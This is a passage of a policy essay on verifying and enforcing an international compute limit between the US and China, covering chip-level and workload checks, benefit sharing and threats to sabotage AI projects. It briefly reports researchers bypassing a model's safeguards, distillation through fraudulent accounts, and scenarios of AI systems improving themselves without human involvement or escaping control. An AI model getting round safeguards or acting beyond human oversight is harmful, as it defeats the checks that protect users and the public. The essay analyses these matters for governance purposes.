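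On-chip features that report a chip's activity would give the most direct evidence of what it is doing, provided the features are secure. Researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing and related security technologies. Manufacturers often cannot repair flaws in finished hardware, so flawed chips may have to be replaced. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

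Measuring how quickly a chip exchanges signals with servers in known places could also help prove its location. Each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Another proposal is to build chips that block prohibited work, but a state would worry that its rival could use the same mechanism to disable the state's computers.

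### Re-running part of a declared workload

So that inspectors can check a declared training run, the operator saves snapshots of the model during training, along with the code and data used between them. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen segments between snapshots and compare the results with the saved ones. Small differences are normal because large parallel calculations do not always give exactly the same result.

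Inspectors need to repeat only a little of the work. Suppose a 90-day run consists of one-hour segments, and the operator has lied about 5% of them. If inspectors repeated 60 segments chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of including at least one the operator lied about, while repeating less than 3% of the run.

Inspectors can check the declared work by re-running it, but they also need evidence that the chips did nothing else. They can add up the computing time that the declared work should have taken and compare it with the time available. If declared work accounts for 97% of the time available on a site's 10,000 H100s over 90 days, the chips could perform about 9 × 10^23 FLOP in the remaining 3% at 40% of peak speed. That is almost enough to reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24, but less than a thousandth of 10^27.

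The operator would have to supply its model, code and data for the re-run, and it would not want a rival to keep copies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a small data centre where the inspecting state would provide and secure the computers and the inspected state would control the exits and communications. Sensitive data could enter, but only a short result, such as whether the work was compliant, could leave. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

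### Chips that the rival designs

While China still buys American accelerators, Washington could make security features a condition of sale. Once China uses its own chips, an American inspector would have to trust a certificate from a chip that Huawei designed and SMIC made. China already has the same problem with American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, and Nvidia denied having built any.

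| Method | Use on chips the rival designs itself |
|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Work as before; less efficient chips need larger sites and more power |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Work as before |
| On-site inspection | Works, but inspectors must test samples to learn the chips' performance |
| Network limits and taps | Work at a site's outside connection; taps between chips may need the designer's help |
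| Power sensors | Need new recordings and tests, since both 2026 trials used an Nvidia H200 |
| Checks built into chips | Work only if the other side can verify the design and the finished chips |
| Re-running workloads | Needs the rival's chips, or code converted for other chips |

To verify a foreign security feature, inspectors could study the chip's design, then take apart a random sample of finished chips layer by layer and compare them with the design. Huawei would have to disclose valuable secrets, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the comparison as an unsolved research problem. Inspectors would also need to know that the tested chips were the same as those in use. Neither government seems likely to rely mainly on the other's security features soon.

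Re-running has a less obvious version of the same problem. Inspectors would get the closest match on Huawei chips, but those chips could contain a hidden function that falsifies the test. Converting the code for Nvidia chips would provide an independent check, though the results would match less closely. Simulating an AI chip in software would avoid using the rival's hardware, but one expert interviewed for the paper estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

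External devices are more promising because a simple sensor is easier to examine than an accelerator. Both states could agree on an open design, watch the sensors being made and take random samples apart. But each would still have to let the other's inspectors attach equipment inside its data centres. Precise monitoring might also need a sensor for every accelerator, which would mean millions of sensors.

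### Showing compliance without exposing too much

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this kind of exposure often prevents agreements. Sometimes any inspection open enough to show compliance would be unsafe for the inspected state, so the states keep arming even though both would prefer a limit. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections there to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services.

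The same problem is more acute in data centres, which may hold military software, customers' data and the parameters of valuable models. Someone who copies a model's parameters has a finished product, whereas an inspector who learns how a missile works still has to build one.

Whether a state accepts this exposure depends on what it would lose without the agreement. In the earlier example, the rival gets 3 per period if it complies and 5 if it breaks the limit undetected. After detection, it gets 0 per period if it depends on foreign chips or 2 if it makes its own. Suppose inspections also reduce its security somewhat in every period the agreement lasts. The table shows how likely detection must be for the rival to comply.

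| Security cost of inspections | Rival depends on foreign chips | Rival makes its own chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |

If the loss of security from inspection exceeds 1, the self-sufficient rival prefers no agreement. Chip independence therefore makes inspection harder to agree on, because the rival will accept less exposure while the other side needs a higher chance of catching violations. These payoffs are only illustrative, but they show why a cheaper or more accurate sensor may not be enough unless inspections also reveal less.

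Privacy-preserving checks are meant to show compliance without revealing the operator's secrets. Hashes commit the operator to its records without disclosing them, and a jointly controlled data centre can test the records and release only the result. Confidential Computing could do something similar on a single chip. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, though these partners had much less reason to attack the system than rival states would.

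These methods still reveal each site's location and rough size. Inspectors could also extract secrets by choosing many narrow tests and combining the answers. The inspected state would therefore want to limit the number of answers or approve the tests beforehand, but if it knew the tests, it could prepare misleading records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests publishing some checks and keeping others secret, or using an AI auditor whose memory both sides could erase afterwards. It is unclear when AI systems will be reliable enough for this.

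In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect privacy-preserving checks to work even if future treaties cover secret military and intelligence computing. They are much less hopeful about AI inside mobile weapons, where the hardware and its uses are harder to inspect without exposing military secrets. Negotiators of a compute limit could reduce this risk by agreeing to keep large AI clusters away from other sensitive facilities.

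### Readiness and trials

According to Harack and colleagues, states cannot verify detailed rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. This would require them to install verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides could trust. Scher and Thiergart also expect most technical methods to need years of research. But they think one kind of secure processor, which would sit beside an accelerator and monitor it, could be ready in under two years and fit existing chips.

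*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives no comparable date. It concludes that states could use whistleblowers and interviews with little preparation, but that violators could probably get around checks on and beside chips until researchers make substantial progress. It considers only computing on the scale of thousands of chips running for months, so its favourable conclusions do not cover a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP.

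Engineers have begun trials of complete systems. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test on two servers with eight H100s each. An independent team will try to defeat the checks without showing Lucid its plan in advance, and the partners have agreed to publish the results even if the checks fail.

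These are the developers' own accounts, and sixteen H100s are far fewer than a cluster of 100,000. The research is also changing quickly. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, presents a design for existing data centres and asks specialists to point out its mistakes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. This would be useful, but rival governments would then have to try to break the device's security, agree on changes and produce it in large numbers.

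If serious work on these tools began in 2027 and took five years, it would end in 2032. By then SMIC might be able to run its AI chip lines without ASML. If supplier states waited for their chip leverage to fade before developing the tools, they could go several years without either strong leverage or reliable inspections. The work would be useful even without an agreement in sight, because both governments could judge a proposed limit better if they knew what they could check.

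### From detection to response

Kimpson's monitor detected training within seconds, but the detection lag in the compliance condition lasts until the other side responds. Inspectors would first have to rule out a false alarm and ask the operator for an explanation. They might then demand more access or a temporary shutdown before governments considered a penalty. An agreement could shorten this process by setting a deadline for each step and treating a refusal to admit inspectors as a violation.

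In the earlier example, a faster response could be enough to make a self-sufficient rival comply, even with the same penalty. But if the other side detects a violation and does nothing, the rival keeps getting 5 instead of the 3 it would get for complying, so it has no reason to stop, no matter how quickly inspectors detect the violation.

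## Sharing AI benefits with a chip-independent state

A state can respond to a violation by withdrawing something the violator values. If China made its own chips, it would have little to fear from a chip cutoff, but it might still want foreign AI models, warnings about dangerous incidents, customers abroad, joint research or a share of AI revenue. If the United States provided these only while China kept to a compute limit, China would lose them if it left the agreement. Neither government has proposed such a trade.

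*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three forms of benefit sharing: sharing the resources that go into AI, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. A country with its own chips has less use for the first, so most of the options here involve access or money.

### Continuing benefits and single payments

In the earlier example of the compliance condition, the rival gets C = 3 per period for complying, T = 5 for breaking the limit before the response, and P = 2 after the response. If the response takes one period, the rival needs a discount factor d of at least 0.67 to comply. If the rival also receives a benefit worth 1 per period, which the supplier withdraws as soon as the rival breaks the limit, C rises to 4 and the required d falls to (5 − 4) / (5 − 2), or 0.33.

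The supplier can stop the benefit that quickly only if the violation is obvious, as when the rival expels the inspectors. A rival that cheats in secret keeps receiving the benefit until the other side responds, which raises T to 6. If the benefit continues even after the response, P also rises to 3, and the benefit no longer affects compliance.

| Benefit worth 1 per period | C | T | P | Minimum d, lag of 1 period | Minimum d, lag of 4 periods |
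|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Stops when the violation begins | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Stops when the other side responds | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Half of it stops at the response | 4 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Never stops | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

When the benefit lasts until the response, only the part the supplier then withdraws affects compliance. If that part is worth w per period, and T, C and P are the payoffs without any benefit, the condition becomes:

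d^k ≥ (T − C) / (T − P + w)

Withdrawing a benefit therefore works like a penalty of the same size, and it is just as weak when the response is slow.

A single payment at signing has no effect on compliance, however large it is. With d = 0.6, keeping the limit is worth 7.5 to the rival and breaking it is worth 8.0. A payment of 2.5 at the start raises these to 10.0 and 10.5, so the rival still breaks the limit. If the same 2.5 is spread out as 1 per period, compliance is worth 10.0 and a secret violation only 9.0. A large payment or an early delivery of chips could persuade a state to sign, but something else would have to keep it in the agreement.

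### Five things China could lose

A useful benefit is one that China values and keeps receiving, that the supplier can withhold, and that does not help China prepare a breakout.

| Benefit | Value to China | Can the supplier withhold it? | Does it keep arriving? | Does it help a breakout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the best American models | High while they are ahead | Yes, within hours | Yes | Yes, if developers train on the outputs |
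| Safety research and incident warnings | Moderate | Future warnings, but not published research | Yes | Usually little |
| Foreign markets for AI products | High | Yes, if enough countries take part | Yes | Only through revenue |
| Joint scientific or medical projects | Moderate | New results, but not skills already learned | Yes | Little in medicine, more in AI research |
| A share of AI revenue | Low unless the share is very large | Yes | Yes | Only through revenue |

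Chinese developers want American models. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all excluded China as of January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of getting around such a restriction and training their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. By Anthropic's count, the companies held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

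This is Anthropic's own account, and Anthropic competes with these companies. If the account is right, model access is valuable partly because it helps a rival catch up, and the rival would keep what it had learned even after being cut off. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen 2024) suggests that a supplier could reduce this risk by offering models one to three generations old, models built for a single purpose such as health care, or access that it monitors and slows down. Each restriction would also make the offer less attractive to a country with good models of its own.

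A compute limit would reduce the value of access to American models. If both countries had to keep their training runs below the same threshold, American developers could no longer stay ahead by training on more compute. They would still have better algorithms, better data and the models they trained before the limit, but Chinese developers might catch up on all three. A higher cap for American developers would preserve more of their lead, so China would have more to lose if Washington withdrew access.

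Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, weaken the threat further. Dennis and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that most of the world could already use free models close to the frontier. A supplier cannot take back a model that someone has downloaded. Several Chinese companies also publish strong open-weight models.

Safety information is easier to share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes could share with their counterparts elsewhere, including testing tools, test results, risk forecasts and open research questions. Sharing these would avoid duplicated work and could build trust. The same kinds of information could help Chinese researchers, although some test results might also show an attacker where a system is weak.

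However, a threat to withhold warnings is not very credible, because an AI accident in China could also harm Americans. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States gives China satellite-tracking data to prevent collisions in space, despite their rivalry. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, even though they had no agreement to limit compute. Incident warnings are worth sharing for their own sake, but threatening to withhold them would do little to enforce an agreement.

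Access to foreign markets comes closest to passing all four tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal to certify states that meet common standards and require them to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A government cannot easily keep out an open-weight model, but it can refuse licences to Chinese cloud services and stop cars or robots at the border.

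Washington would first have to open some of its own market to China, because it can only threaten to withdraw access that China has. A Commerce Department rule from January 2025, for example, bars carmakers from selling cars with Chinese connectivity software in the United States from the 2027 model year. The two governments do exchange market access, and their September 2026 summit produced a $30 billion arrangement for reciprocal tariff cuts, according to Mint. But most of China's potential customers live in other countries, whose governments would have to give up cheap Chinese products to punish a violation that might not concern them much.

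Joint research could also continue for as long as the agreement did. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that would develop or acquire advanced AI and give its members legitimate access to it. A shared project on new medicines would add less to China's ability to break a compute limit than a shared AI laboratory would. Exclusion from joint research might not hurt China for long, though. The US Congress has restricted NASA's cooperation with China since 2011, and China has built its own space station in that time.

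Money is the most flexible benefit. Dennis and colleagues discuss the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. They also consider a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. A supplier could stop either kind of payment. But China is too rich for a modest sum to change its policy, and American voters would probably oppose a large one. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, and most aid goes to countries much poorer than China.

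Justen mentions an escrow arrangement, in which each state deposits assets with a third party and loses them if it breaks the agreement. This would avoid the need for yearly payments. But Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so China might not trust any third party within their reach.

### Proposals and near-equal rivals

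Most proposals for benefit sharing are meant for countries that are far behind in AI. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an alliance led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would commit to regulating their most advanced AI systems, sharing the benefits of safe ones (especially with developing countries), and stopping non-members from undermining the arrangement. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and AI software.

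O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme would let a state leave with the chips and model parameters it had received. He wants benefits that help the recipient but are "robust to their defection", which is close to the condition that w must be large. He also acknowledges that China is trying to build an independent chip industry, and that if it succeeded, the scheme would be seriously weakened unless China joined. If China could make its own chips, it would lose only the software and whatever else the members shared if expelled, and it could replace much of the software.

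Dennis and colleagues discuss rivals only briefly. They suggest that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position in AI, it might share some benefits with competitors to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. The United States would not have that dominance over a China with its own chips and nearly equal AI models, and China would want more than reassurance. The paper also cites models of AI competition in which sharing technology encourages a race, because the state that is behind starts to think it can win.

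Justen argues that a state giving up something as important as its advanced AI programme might demand a share of power as well as benefits. Otherwise, the United States could later withdraw the benefits and leave China with little in return for its restraint. China's share of power could be a copy of the most advanced models or a veto over how the United States develops and uses them. A copy would be a poor way to sustain compliance, since China could keep it after a violation. China would lose a veto if the agreement ended, but no American government is likely to give a rival that much control over its most important technology.

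Generous offers might also backfire. Justen notes that if states expect a reward for slowing down, they may first speed up to gain bargaining power.

More recent work mostly focuses on other kinds of states. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends giving other countries access to useful AI applications so that they feel less need for their own frontier compute. That might appeal to a country still deciding whether to build large data centres, but China has already decided to build them. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) concentrates on developing countries that risk missing out on AI altogether.

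### Atoms for Peace and Article IV

The best-known precedent is civilian nuclear assistance. In a speech at the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Under his Atoms for Peace programme, the United States supplied research reactors and fuel to dozens of countries and trained their scientists. Recipients promised to use the help only for peaceful purposes.

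Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as a state keeps its promises not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons. Members that can must also help others through the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. O'Keefe writes that some people in developing countries feel the International Atomic Energy Agency's assistance has fallen short of what it promised.

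Scholars disagree about whether this assistance encouraged restraint or spread the ability to make bombs. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar link for the agency's own assistance with producing and processing nuclear fuel. Some of these countries may have sought help because they already wanted a bomb, so the correlation may exaggerate the effect of assistance.

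Nicholas Miller reached a more favourable conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), finding that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Such programmes increase a state's technical skill, but they also attract more foreign scrutiny and make sanctions more damaging, because the state's reactors need foreign fuel and parts.

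These findings can be consistent. A recipient keeps research reactors and training whatever it does later. India, for example, used a reactor supplied by Canada to make plutonium for a bomb. But a power reactor needs regular deliveries of fuel, which a supplier can withhold. For AI, this favours sharing services that run on the supplier's computers over sharing equipment, model parameters or training in how to build advanced systems.

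The clearest case of assistance in exchange for restraint is the United Arab Emirates, which agreed in 2009 not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel in return for access to American nuclear technology. But it had no enrichment plant, so this was more like a country promising never to start a chip industry than like China restraining one it had already built.

Iran already had an enrichment plant when the International Atomic Energy Agency suspended 22 of its 55 or so technical projects in Iran in March 2007, and the country continued enriching uranium. An earlier cutoff may have done harm. The United States had supplied a research reactor in Tehran in the 1960s and stopped providing fuel after the 1979 revolution. Iran later bought fuel from Argentina. When talks about another foreign supply failed, it began enriching uranium to 20% in 2010, saying the reactor needed the fuel. Iran may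 have wanted to do this anyway, but the fuel shortage gave it a civilian justification.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

The US government can cut off access to AI models quickly, as it did in June 2026. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later, the government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

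The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Lutnick confirmed the decision on social media (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The government had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

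The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities in its tests. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model was no more dangerous than others, and the test was narrow. But if Chinese models can do much of what American ones can, China would lose less from a cutoff.

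A supplier could therefore withdraw model access within hours of discovering a violation, whereas a servicing cutoff might take more than a year to hurt chip factories. But the June order was not a response to a broken agreement, and it affected customers in friendly countries. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the suspension had raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, according to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). A Chinese government would have even more reason to avoid relying on American models.

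Justen observes that a benefit the provider can easily revoke requires more trust. In the earlier example, a rival that expected to receive the benefit only half the time would need a d of at least 0.57 instead of 0.50. An agreement could reduce this doubt by allowing suspension only after inspectors report a violation, or by running the shared models in a third country. American presidents would still be tempted to make an exception for national security. Justen adds that if AI made one country so powerful that it could break its promises with almost no consequences, the usual ways of making promises credible might stop working.

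### China's own offers

China also offers to share AI. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it listed "shared benefits" as one of three principles and promised developing countries help with infrastructure and access to AI products, according to Dennis and colleagues. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that China would help these countries build their own capabilities, and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies, The Daily Jagran reports.

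China has not tied these offers to a compute limit, but they would make it harder for Washington to threaten China with the loss of foreign markets. Joining a ban on Chinese AI would do serious harm to a country that runs its public services on a Chinese cloud platform, and China could withdraw the platform in return. O'Keefe expects an American-led scheme to compete with Chinese offers that come with fewer conditions. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* argues that benefit sharing is likely to strengthen the dominance of the United States and China. Developing countries may prefer to take help from both, which would at least reduce their dependence on either.

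Foreign customers would also give China something to lose. A Chinese cloud company with contracts in 50 countries would lose more from trade restrictions than one that sold only at home. But this would help enforce a compute limit only if enough of those countries were willing to impose the restrictions.

Benefits could also give the United States a reason to comply. Beijing keeps most American AI services out of its market. If it licensed some of them for medicine or engineering while the limit lasted, American companies would earn money from the agreement and might lobby Washington to keep it. Both governments would take a risk they now avoid, since Beijing would be letting its companies depend on American software and Washington would be giving Chinese developers more model outputs to train on.

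## Threats to sabotage AI projects

A state could also threaten to respond to a violation by disabling the violator's AI project. That threat does not depend on who made the violator's chips, so it might still work after a chip cutoff no longer would. But the target could treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons.

The best-known version of the idea is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper calls the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

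Their argument has five steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and if it lost control of the system, they would be in danger too.
2. Rivals could not rely on its promise to use the system peacefully.
3. They can see the project coming, because it needs huge data centres and they can spy on its developers.
4. They can disrupt it, by means that range from covert interference to military strikes.
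5. A state that seeks dominance should therefore expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, and has little reason to try.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers already face the threat of sabotage from each other, and that governments should make the situation more stable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, recommend that states agree on an escalation ladder, a series of responses from mild to severe, and discuss which projects would provoke a response. They expect the threat to deter dangerous projects for some years, until states can verify each other's restraint.

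Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a 70% chance that, if the United States is ahead, China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China does expect this, the paper gives a 60% chance that it would sabotage American projects enough to delay them by six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that China sabotages the projects and the United States backs down. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China sabotages the projects and the United States does not back down.

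### Disruption under agreed rules

Scher and colleagues would write the threat into their proposed treaty. Any member could take "Protective Actions" against a state or group, inside or outside the agreement, if it had credible evidence of a forbidden project to build superintelligence. These could include cyber operations, seizing chips or destroying hardware. They would have to be proportionate and a last resort, so except in emergencies the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

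The acting state would publish a statement naming the activities it was targeting and the conditions for stopping. It could not annex territory or use the action to change a government. It would have to stop once the coalition certified that the forbidden activity had ended, or once the target had verifiably given up or destroyed the chips. Members would promise not to retaliate against an action that followed these rules, and the Executive Council would review each action.

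A member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council called for an inspection of a suspected site, the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope these deadlines are short enough that states will wait for a ruling before they act.

Without such rules, each government decides for itself which projects are intolerable, and its rival may not find out until it is attacked. The treaty would set a known threshold, provide evidence from inspectors and publish terms for ending an attack. But a member could attack without approval. Inspecting a suspected site would require the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would also judge for itself whether an attack on it had been proportionate, and so whether its promise not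 to retaliate applied.

The rules seem more useful against third countries. If the United States and China both wanted to stop a project elsewhere, a treaty could help them coordinate and limit their action, much as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against nuclear proliferation.

### Comparison with a chip cutoff

| | Chip or servicing cutoff | Covert interference | Military strike |
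|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A year or more against a state with its own chip factories | Possibly days, after long preparation | Hours |
| Reversibility | Deliveries can resume | The target may recover its work, but not its trust in its systems | The target has to rebuild |
| Deniability | None | Possible, at least for a time | Almost none |
| Legality | Mostly a matter of national export law and trade rules | Disputed | Unlawful without Security Council approval or a valid claim of self-defence |
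| Likely escalation | Trade retaliation | Counter-sabotage | War |

A cutoff works slowly, which makes it a poor response to a breakout but leaves time to negotiate. A strike might stop a breakout, but a government that attacked on a false alarm could not undo the damage.

Scher and colleagues base the legal case on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that superintelligence could develop too fast for states to wait. Article 51 refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept it against a danger that is still developing. Members could not relax this rule by agreement among themselves, because the Charter overrides other treaties that conflict with it.

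### Noticing the project and drawing the line

A threat of sabotage can deter a forbidden project only if the government making the threat would detect the project in time. Under a limit as low as the draft treaty's, a hidden cluster could finish a forbidden run within days, before that government had decided what to do. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a forbidden run would take months, which would give the government a realistic chance to respond.

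Hendrycks and colleagues focus on capabilities instead of compute. Their main example of a red line, an act that would provoke a response, is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, doubts that this line is usable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that automation increases gradually, so a state could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and foreign intelligence agencies know less than developers.

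Some researchers think recursive self-improvement could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years under most projections. Delaney notes that deterrence requires progress at a moderate speed. If progress is too fast, China may not notice in time, and if it is too slow, the leader may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking.

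Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, while MAIM has nothing comparable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter too. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is. But a cyberattack that blacks out a country is obvious once it has happened, while a training run in a closed building can go unnoticed.

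A compute limit such as 10^27 FLOP would be a much clearer line, but it would not make the threat believable. A government might risk war to stop a rival from dominating the world, but it would be unlikely to do so because a company exceeded a training limit by 10%. China could test the threat with small violations, each of which would make it less credible.

MIRI also finds the original proposal's argument circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat. Verification negotiated for a compute limit would avoid this problem, because the inspections would come first.

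### Whether an attack would stop the project

MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes the forbidden project likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the violator worse off even if the project succeeds. Sabotage is mainly a form of denial. The more the target wants the project, the more reliable sabotage has to be to deter it.

Suppose restraint is worth C to a state, a completed project is worth W, and a project that its rival has sabotaged leaves it with S. If sabotage succeeds with probability q, the state holds back when:

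C ≥ (1 − q)W + qS, or q ≥ (W − C) / (W − S)

With C = 3, the required probabilities are:

| Value of the completed project (W) | Sabotage leaves the state with 2 | Sabotage leaves it with 3 | Sabotage and wider punishment leave it with −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 100% | 23% |
| 100 | 99% | 100% | 81% |

The middle column corresponds to an objection by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that halting a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to an attack. If so, the state may as well continue unless the attack is certain to succeed. Wider punishment reduces how likely the attack must be to succeed to deter the state, but it means attacking targets other than AI projects, which makes a larger war more likely.

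Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it continued anyway, its rivals would learn that it was hostile. These are real advantages, but they amount to slowing a violator down, and a compute limit requires the violator to stop.

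Repeated sabotage may also only delay a project. Suppose a project needs 12 months of work, and every six months an attack destroys four months of progress. The project still finishes after 24 months. To stop it for good, the attacker would have to destroy progress as fast as the target made it, even though the target would learn from each attack. In the war games that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides carried on more slowly.

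Chip self-sufficiency weakens the threat of sabotage somewhat, because it makes recovery easier. A country that relies on imports could not replace destroyed accelerators if its suppliers also cut it off. If Huawei made 1 million H100-equivalents a year, as Epoch AI expects by 2028, it could replace 100,000 in about five weeks. At 12 million a year, it would need three days. Rebuilding the data centres and their power supply would take much longer, so an attack could still cause a serious delay.

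Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the largest projects are easier to disrupt because they depend on enormous data centres and fragile supply chains. China is trying to remove the supply-chain weakness, at least for chips.

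### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nobody is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to enforce a limit, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear programmes. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq never rebuilt it. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq's work towards a bomb had been drifting until then, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme with far more money and staff. That programme ran until the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it, and inspectors, who had been able to visit Osirak, did not find it for a decade.

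Syria responded differently in 2007, when Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building. It did not retaliate or rebuild, and it denied that the building had been a reactor. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's leaders to do nothing. A secret attack on an AI project might likewise make it easier for the target to do nothing, but only if the target also wanted to keep the project secret.

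Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The United States and Israel reportedly built it. MIRI cites an estimate that it affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines, and Ivanka Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) found little sign that the worm had slowed Iranian enrichment overall. The attack also did not lead to war, which may have been part of its appeal.

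Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later with strikes that included the underground plant at Fordow. According to a leaked early American intelligence assessment, the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months. The Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed the next day. That round of fighting stayed limited, but inspectors could no longer account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. Under a compute limit, losing inspectors could matter more than destroying one data centre, because nobody would know where the remaining chips were.

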